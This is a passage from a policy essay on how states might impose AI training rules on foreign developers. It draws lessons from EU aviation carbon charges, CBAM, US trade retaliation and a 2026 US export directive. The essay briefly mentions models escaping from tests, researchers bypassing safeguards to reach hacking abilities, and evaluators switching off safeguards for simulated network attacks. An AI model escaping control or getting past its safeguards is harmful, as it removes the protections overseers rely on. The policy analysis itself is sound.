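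For ordinary commercial products, a ban that businesses obey seems likely to protect most of their customers, even if some employees break it. It would do little about criminals who want a model without safeguards, because they can run a copy at home without seeking approval. Stopping them would require acting before the developer releases the parameters, and therefore having influence over the developer.

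Gomes also distinguishes a ban that offers no alternative from one that offers supervised access, such as a monitored and subsidised cloud service. The second should keep more users where officials can see what they do. A regulator could provide such access by letting a local company sponsor an open-weight model whose developer won't cooperate. The sponsor would test the model, filter its answers, monitor use and report incidents. It couldn't prove how the developer had contained its tests, but it could meet most duties that protect residents, and a duty to guard the parameters serves little purpose once they are public.

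These duties should apply to any business that offers the model to others, even if it changed the model too little to count as a provider under the EU's computing test.

### One model for the regulator and another for everyone else

A developer could offer only its compliant models in the regulating state, much as a steelmaker could send only its cleanest steel to Europe. Suppose Northfield offers Aspen 2 there with complete documentation, but trains Aspen 3 for other countries in a laboratory with weak security and an unreliable sandbox.

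This still mostly protects residents, because the model they use meets the requirements. The regulator has to check that they are actually getting that model. It can open ordinary accounts, ask the questions it used in the official tests and investigate if the answers differ sharply. Some residents will still reach Aspen 3 through a VPN, and criminals abroad may use it against residents who don't use it themselves.

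Keeping Aspen 3 off the market does nothing to prevent dangers during training. A thief can steal the model, or it can escape from a test, whether or not the regulating state allows its sale. But if the rules cover all of a developer's advanced models, the regulator can threaten to withdraw permission to sell Aspen 2.

Carrying out that threat would take a safe model away from residents because of an unsafe one they don't use. It would also be harder to defend under trade law, since Canada could argue that excluding Aspen 2 doesn't protect anybody who uses it. The regulator could answer that a stolen or escaped model endangers residents too. It would have a better case if it began with fines and gave Northfield time to fix the laboratory.

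Northfield might also put Aspen 3 in a separate company, so the law should cover every company under the same control. The duty to disclose a model's ancestry would matter too, because without it Northfield could distil Aspen 3 into a smaller model and present the smaller model to the regulator as the product of a careful laboratory.

### What a state loses by excluding a model

Excluding DeepSeek's app did little harm to most Europeans, because they had good substitutes. Excluding one of the leading American models could do much more harm, depending on how much less capable the next best model is and how much more it costs to do the same work.

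Falling prices give a rough idea of the second amount. Gomes cites 2025 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, and about 40-fold for middling tasks. At the slowest rate, prices fall about threefold in six months, so a substitute whose prices were six months behind would cost about three times as much for the same work. At 40-fold a year, it would cost about six times as much.

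In the worked example, customers in the regulating state spent $4 billion a year on the developer's model. Suppose they could move nine-tenths of their work to another leading model at the same price, but the remaining $400 million of work needed a substitute that cost three times as much. They would pay an extra $800 million a year. This estimate leaves out work that no substitute could do, which might be the most valuable part. The loss could also shrink within months if another developer caught up.

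In Belarus and Cuba, where access to American AI services is limited, many users chose DeepSeek instead. Microsoft estimates that overall AI use is low in both countries, but low incomes and poor internet connections may explain much of that, rather than the lack of American models.

A state can also lose security benefits by excluding a model. If the model can find software flaws, and attackers abroad can use it but local defenders can't, the exclusion may leave residents less safe.

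A government can face political backlash even when it hasn't excluded a product. In June 2026 Apple postponed its Siri AI assistant on iPhones and iPads in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. *Siri AI in ritardo in Europa* (Galluccio, 2026) reports that the Commission called the delay Apple's own decision. European customers had to wait either way, and many probably never read the Commission's reply.

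A regulator can reduce these losses by refusing general release but letting hospitals, researchers or security teams use the model under supervision. The American order on DeepSeek similarly lets an agency ask to keep a product if removing it would harm critical work. Such exceptions need clear conditions and an expiry date, or businesses will have little reason to look for a substitute.

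## Dealing with the governments of exporting states

If the regulator keeps Northfield's model off the market, Northfield will probably complain to the Canadian government. Canada could adopt a similar rule, so that Canadian inspectors did most of the checking, or ask the regulating state to accept its existing rules as equivalent. It could also retaliate with tariffs or forbid Northfield to comply. If the regulating state depended heavily on Canadian models, Canada could threaten to cut off the supply.

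Governments have already used most of these responses against EU climate rules, with very different results for airlines and for steel.

### The EU's charge on foreign airlines

In 2008 the EU decided to bring aviation into its carbon market from 1 January 2012. The law required airlines, wherever they were based, to hold permits for all the emissions from nearly every commercial flight that took off from or landed at an EU airport. American airlines objected that on a flight from San Francisco to London, only 9% of the emissions occurred in EU airspace, with 29% in American airspace, 37% over Canada and 25% over the high seas.

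The cost was small. Suppose the flight released 200 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the airline got free permits for 85% of that. At the 2012 price of about €7 a tonne, it would have paid about €210 for the whole plane. The law also had an equivalence clause, which let the EU exempt flights arriving from a country that took its own measures to limit their effect on the climate.

An American airline association and three airlines challenged the law in London, and the English court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which upheld the law in December 2011. It held that the main aviation treaty, the Chicago Convention, did not bind the EU because the EU had never joined it. It also rejected the argument that the EU was regulating foreign airspace. The law applied to planes only because they used EU airports, and the EU could make that use conditional on permits for the whole flight.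 A rule that makes the sale of an AI model conditional on how the developer trained it relies on the same reasoning.

The ruling did not reduce foreign opposition. In February 2012 China forbade its airlines to take part without government approval, and India told its airlines not to submit emissions data. That month more than 20 governments, including the United States, China, India and Russia, met in Moscow and agreed on a list of possible countermeasures, such as extra charges on European airlines and a halt to talks on new routes. Airbus said that China was holding up orders for long-haul aircraft worth about $12 billion. The US Congress passed a law that let the transport secretary forbid American airlines to comply.

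By May 2012, all the airlines except eight Chinese and two Indian ones had reported their emissions. But in November the European Commission proposed to "stop the clock" for flights to and from other continents, to give the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, time to agree on a global scheme. The first permits were not due until April 2013, so the EU retreated before any airline had to pay for a long-haul flight.

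In 2016 ICAO's members agreed on a weaker scheme, under which airlines buy credits to offset emissions above a baseline. Governments had asked ICAO to deal with these emissions as early as 1997, so the EU's law may have sped up the agreement. But the EU backed down when large countries threatened its aircraft industry, even though its law was legally sound, the price was low and nearly all airlines reported their emissions.

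### Why CBAM has lasted longer

The retreat made European politicians wary of charging for emissions abroad. *The European Union's CBAM* (Mehling, Dolphin and Ritz, 2024) describes the retreat as a cautionary tale that helped to delay a border charge on goods for years. The Commission had drafted legislation for such a charge in 2007, and members of the European Parliament tried again in 2016. The idea gained support after the first Trump administration withdrew from the Paris climate agreement and raised tariffs, which left the EU with less goodwill to lose.

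Foreign governments have objected to CBAM. Brazil, South Africa, India and China tried to put "unilateral and coercive" trade measures on the agenda of the 2023 UN climate summit. In August 2026 the US ambassador to the EU called CBAM protectionist, and the Commission denied it, according to S&P Global's *Brussels defends CBAM after US ambassador's protectionism claim* (2026). By October the US trade office was examining whether the charge and its planned expansion harm American producers, as Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade* reports.

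Unlike the aviation law, CBAM makes the EU importer pay. China could order its airlines not to hand in permits, but it can't order a German steel buyer to do anything. It could forbid Chinese steelworks to share their emissions data, but their customers would have to use default emissions values instead, and most of those steelworks would lose business.

CBAM also gives foreign governments a financial reason to cooperate, because importers can deduct a carbon price the producer has already paid. If a country's steelworks send the EU a million tonnes of steel a year and the charge is €69 a tonne, the EU collects €69 million a year, but the country can keep some of that money by pricing carbon itself. Mehling and colleagues think this provision probably explains why finance ministries and heavy industry, which usually oppose carbon pricing, have become more open to it.

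It is too early to say that CBAM has succeeded where the aviation law failed. Importers cannot buy certificates until February 2027, so CBAM has not yet passed the stage at which the EU gave up applying the aviation law to foreign airlines.

### How much carbon pricing did CBAM cause?

The European Commission calls CBAM a catalyst for carbon pricing. It reports that the 80 carbon taxes and trading systems operating in 2025 covered about 28% of global emissions. Coverage was about 24% a year earlier, and most of the increase came from China, which extended its national market to steel, cement and aluminium.

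Some of the growth in carbon pricing after the EU adopted CBAM would have happened anyway. China had planned to include heavy industry in its national carbon market before the Commission proposed CBAM in 2021, though CBAM may have affected when China acted and which industries it chose.

The best evidence comes from governments that gave CBAM as a reason for their own carbon policies. Mehling and colleagues quote a Turkish government programme that promises a trading system compatible with CBAM, and note that Taiwan's 2023 climate law provides for its own border charge. For Brazil, India, Indonesia, Vietnam and several other countries, they rely on press reports in which officials or businesses mention CBAM. These reports are weaker evidence, because a minister who wants a carbon tax for other reasons may find it convenient to blame the EU.

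Mehling and colleagues estimate that CBAM covers at most 0.6% of global emissions, while new and expanded systems in six countries could cover another 12.5%. If CBAM caused only a tenth of that added coverage, the emissions covered abroad because of it would still be about twice those it covers directly. But the 12.5% assumes that governments complete these systems, and it doesn't account for how low their prices might be.

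*The Global Effects of Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms* (Clausing, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) tests this incentive with a model of the world's aluminium and steel plants. In the model, China would lose $19.69 billion by joining Europe in a carbon tax of $100 a tonne without border charges, and $18.22 billion with them, about 7% less. The charges reduce the loss, as the Commission hopes, but China would still need other reasons to join. The modelled tax is also far higher than China's actual carbon price, and a border charge could more easily persuade a government to take a small step that it was already considering.

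CBAM has probably had the most influence on the timing and design of carbon pricing in countries that sell a lot of steel, cement or aluminium to the EU, such as Türkiye. Some governments may copy only the part that suits them, for example by charging for carbon only on exports to the EU or by relabelling an existing fuel tax as a carbon price. *Developments in Border Carbon Adjustments in the 119th Congress and Abroad* (Burton, Windorf and Ye, 2026) describes some US proposals that would charge imports for carbon without any domestic carbon price.

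### Would governments copy an AI rule?

An AI training rule raises no revenue that the exporting state could keep, so it lacks CBAM's financial incentive. It could instead offer to accept the exporting state's own inspections. If Canada had inspectors whom the regulating state trusted, Northfield would deal with one inspectorate instead of several, and its trade secrets would stay in Canada. Governments that consider advanced AI a matter of national security may value that more than money. The regulating state has to make the offer in the law itself. The aviation law had an equivalence clause, but it did not persuade the EU's main opponents, who rejected the EU's authority to set the conditions at all.

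An AI rule is also more like the aviation law in that it binds a company whose own government can order it not to comply. Such orders don't always work. In 2018 the EU forbade European companies to comply with renewed American sanctions on Iran, but the French oil company Total left Iran anyway because it feared losing access to American banks. China's order to its airlines worked better, since the state owned the largest ones. A developer caught between two governments will probably obey the one that can do it more harm, which for most leading developers is their own.

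Accepting substitutes for secret records would reduce this risk. Applying the rules to local businesses as well, as CBAM does, would also reduce it, though these businesses know little about how developers train their models.

### American pressure on foreign digital rules

Most leading developers outside China are American, so the US government's reaction matters most. Since early 2025, the government has treated foreign regulation of American technology companies as a trade dispute. In February 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to examine foreign rules that he considered discriminatory. The Next Web's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* reports that the order named two EU laws, one on competition in digital markets and one on the duties of online platforms.

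The main US weapon is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government investigate a foreign practice and respond with tariffs or other restrictions. Trump threatened to use it in September 2025 after the Commission fined Google $3.5 billion (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). In December the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. The companies it named include Mistral AI, a French company and Europe's best-known model developer, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*.

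The threats grew in 2026. In June Trump promised an immediate 100% tariff on countries that tax digital services, as CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* reports. On 23 July the Commission fined Google another €890 million. The next day Trump said the United States would open a formal investigation into the EU's trade practices (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* notes that the investigation would take months and that EU officials hoped to settle the dispute through talks.

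The United States sometimes carries out such threats, as it did with Brazil. After a year-long investigation, USTR (2026) announced a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods on 15 July 2026. Its complaints included court orders to remove content from American social media and the favourable treatment of Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. But it also cited ethanol, deforestation and corruption, so nobody can say how much of the tariff was a response to digital rules.

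None of these disputes concerned AI safety, and the United States might object less to a rule against stolen models than to a tax. But some of its arguments would also apply to AI safety rules. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), which responded to the July fine, the trade representative called EU demands on Google's Android and search services "de facto forced technology transfer". A demand for training code would invite the same complaint.

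Retaliation can cost far more than the original penalty. The maximum fine in the worked example was $600 million. A 10% retaliatory tariff on $60 billion of annual imports from the regulating state would come to $6 billion a year, although importers and consumers in the exporting state would bear part of it. The industries hurt by the tariff might have nothing to do with AI, and they would lobby the regulating state to give in.

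The EU has so far kept fining American companies despite the threats, although it may have softened some decisions privately. Smaller economies are less able to resist. In June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax, a day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A legislator in a small country should therefore assume that the government could trade away a rule aimed at American developers in an unrelated negotiation. The rule would be harder to bargain away if several countries had adopted it.

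### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department showed that it could also cut off the supply of a model. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use the company's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everybody.

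The government acted after another American company reportedly warned officials that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and gained access to dangerous hacking abilities. It was not retaliating against a foreign rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other models had them too.

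The legal basis was new and disputed. In three earlier opinions, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. One ground in the letter was the risk of military intelligence use in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to every country, including allies. An American customer with employees in Canada sued.

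On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted a group of trusted partners from its directive for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. It withdrew the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls later told Congress other agencies had not reviewed the directive and did not need to.

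The restrictions lasted only 18 days, but foreign governments could see that one department had withdrawn two leading models worldwide by letter. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity* that businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts. A government in a dispute over a training rule would have to consider that the United States might deliberately cut off its access.

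### Steel has many sellers

The EU could introduce CBAM without much fear that foreign steelworks would stop selling to it. Ukraine and Türkiye, the largest suppliers of the goods CBAM covers, provided only about 14% and 12% of the tonnage between late 2023 and mid-2025. If one country refused to sell, European manufacturers could buy elsewhere, use up their stocks or order more from European plants.

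An importer of leading AI models has few alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced models. A customer can't stockpile a model's answers, and remote access can end within a day. Building a domestic replacement takes years, and the cost of training a leading model has been rising by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year.

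Open-weight models offer some protection, because no government can switch off a copy already on somebody's computer. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in July 2026. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got that performance. Still, Kimi K3 was a usable but clearly worse substitute for the American models, at least for computer security work.

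A strict training rule could remove this protection by keeping undocumented open-weight models off the market. Sponsorship by a local company would preserve some of it, and the state could also keep tested copies for emergencies.

Cutting off supply also costs the exporting state money. In the worked example, the developer would lose $2 billion a year in profit, and its customers might move permanently to a rival in another country. The threat is therefore most believable when it covers only one new model or a few weeks of access. Some importing states can also make threats. The Netherlands, for example, has ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

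Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control and pool resources with their neighbours. Of these, guarantees would help a regulator most, provided they included a notice period long enough for hospitals and banks to switch to other models. But the exporting state might promise continued access only if the regulating state dropped its training rule.

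### An international body that certifies states

Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 to replace such confrontations with an International AI Organization. It would set minimum safety standards for civilian AI and certify states rather than companies. Each state would license and inspect its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the state did this properly. States with little expertise could ask it to monitor their companies.

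Members would enforce the standards by banning imports of products that contain or depend on AI from uncertified states and by refusing to export advanced chips to those states. After a transition period, a state might have to apply both measures to keep its own certificate. Countries often prefer to leave the cost of imposing sanctions to others. The requirement is meant to discourage this, because a country that traded with an uncertified state could lose access to everyone else's market.

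They modelled the proposal on three existing organisations:

| Field | Who checks governments | What happens if a government fails |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | ICAO audits how well states supervise air safety | Other states can restrict flights by its airlines; the United States, for example, bars them from adding routes |
| Shipping | The International Maritime Organization audits states that register ships | Foreign ports inspect ships and can detain unsafe ones |
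| Money laundering | The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has its members assess one another | It publishes a list of weak states, and banks elsewhere check their customers more closely |

In all three, the international body mostly inspects governments, and national authorities or private businesses impose the consequences. This arrangement would suit AI, because a government that would never let foreign officials into its leading laboratory might let them examine the national agency that inspects it. Trager and colleagues see this as an advantage over a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites.

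The precedents are weaker for powerful states. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not put it on its public lists. An AI organisation would face a harder case if the United States or China failed to meet its standards. Other members would have to give up the best models and many products that depend on them, so they would be strongly tempted to certify the country anyway. The threat to withhold chips has a similar weakness, because it depends mainly on American cooperation and would do little against the United States.

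Aviation regulators also largely agree on what makes a plane safe, but AI regulators have no comparable standard for training. Trager and colleagues accept that their scheme needs such agreement first. The scheme excludes military and intelligence projects, so a government could avoid the standards by moving its most dangerous work into those projects. A careless developer could also benefit from a certificate earned by the good conduct of other developers in the same jurisdiction.

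One proposal expressed the hope that governments could agree on the structure of a new organisation within six months of a global summit. More than three years later, no such organisation exists. The proposal also suggested that a smaller group could start and let others join, which looks more realistic.

### Clubs and shared audits

The G7 countries founded FATF in 1989 with a small membership, and more than 200 jurisdictions have since committed to its standards. An AI club might start the same way, with a few states that agree on a list of evidence and refuse any advanced model without it. A developer would be less likely to leave eight markets than one. Retaliation would also be harder, because the exporting state would have to retaliate against every member or explain why it had singled one out.

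The EU, however, retreated from its aviation law even though it had a large market and 27 member states, because its opponents were also numerous and could threaten industries that mattered to it. A club of AI importers would need to bring in at least one exporting state early, or persuade developers to support it on the grounds that one set of rules is cheaper to comply with than eight.

States could cooperate without identical laws through equivalence, in which one state accepts that another's rules achieve the same result. Clausing and colleagues point out that the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism exempts goods from Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland, whose producers already pay the EU carbon price. Equivalence is harder to judge when the rules cannot be expressed as a price. The European Commission approved two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States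 that the EU's Court of Justice struck down, in 2015 and 2020, largely because American intelligence agencies could obtain the data. A developer that relied on a similar approval for AI could suddenly lose access to the market.

Mutual recognition of audits requires less trust. Each state keeps its own rules but accepts reports from other states' inspectors on whether a developer meets them. If eight states each required a separate inspection costing $10 million, Northfield would pay $80 million. With mutual recognition, it would pay for one inspection, plus any extra work needed to answer individual states' questions.

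The EU and the United States rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. Before accepting European inspections, American officials assessed the inspectorate of every EU country, finishing in 2019. AI regulators would need similar checks, because developers would otherwise choose the participating country with the most lenient inspectors. Participating governments should be able to read each other's full inspection reports, repeat a sample of inspections and suspend recognition of an inspectorate that misses serious problems.

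| Arrangement | What governments must agree on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Certification of states | Common standards, an international body and trade penalties | Members may not dare to penalise a powerful state |
| Club with a common rule | One list of duties and evidence | It may include no state with a leading developer |
| Equivalence | That different rules give similar protection | A court or new government can end it suddenly |
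| Mutual recognition of audits | That each other's inspectors are competent | Developers may look for the most lenient inspector |

Shared audits are the most practical place to start, since two regulators can try one at a single laboratory without a treaty. They would also give a later club or international body some evidence about which inspections work.

Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies may provide a forum for negotiating with exporting states. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that the country would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States, China and the EU all belong to the G20, so the main exporting and importing states would be present. G20 agreements are not legally binding, and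 members that disagree about AI may accept only general principles. A shared format for incident reports, or an agreement to let each other's auditors observe an inspection, would be modest but would help a regulator more than another declaration.
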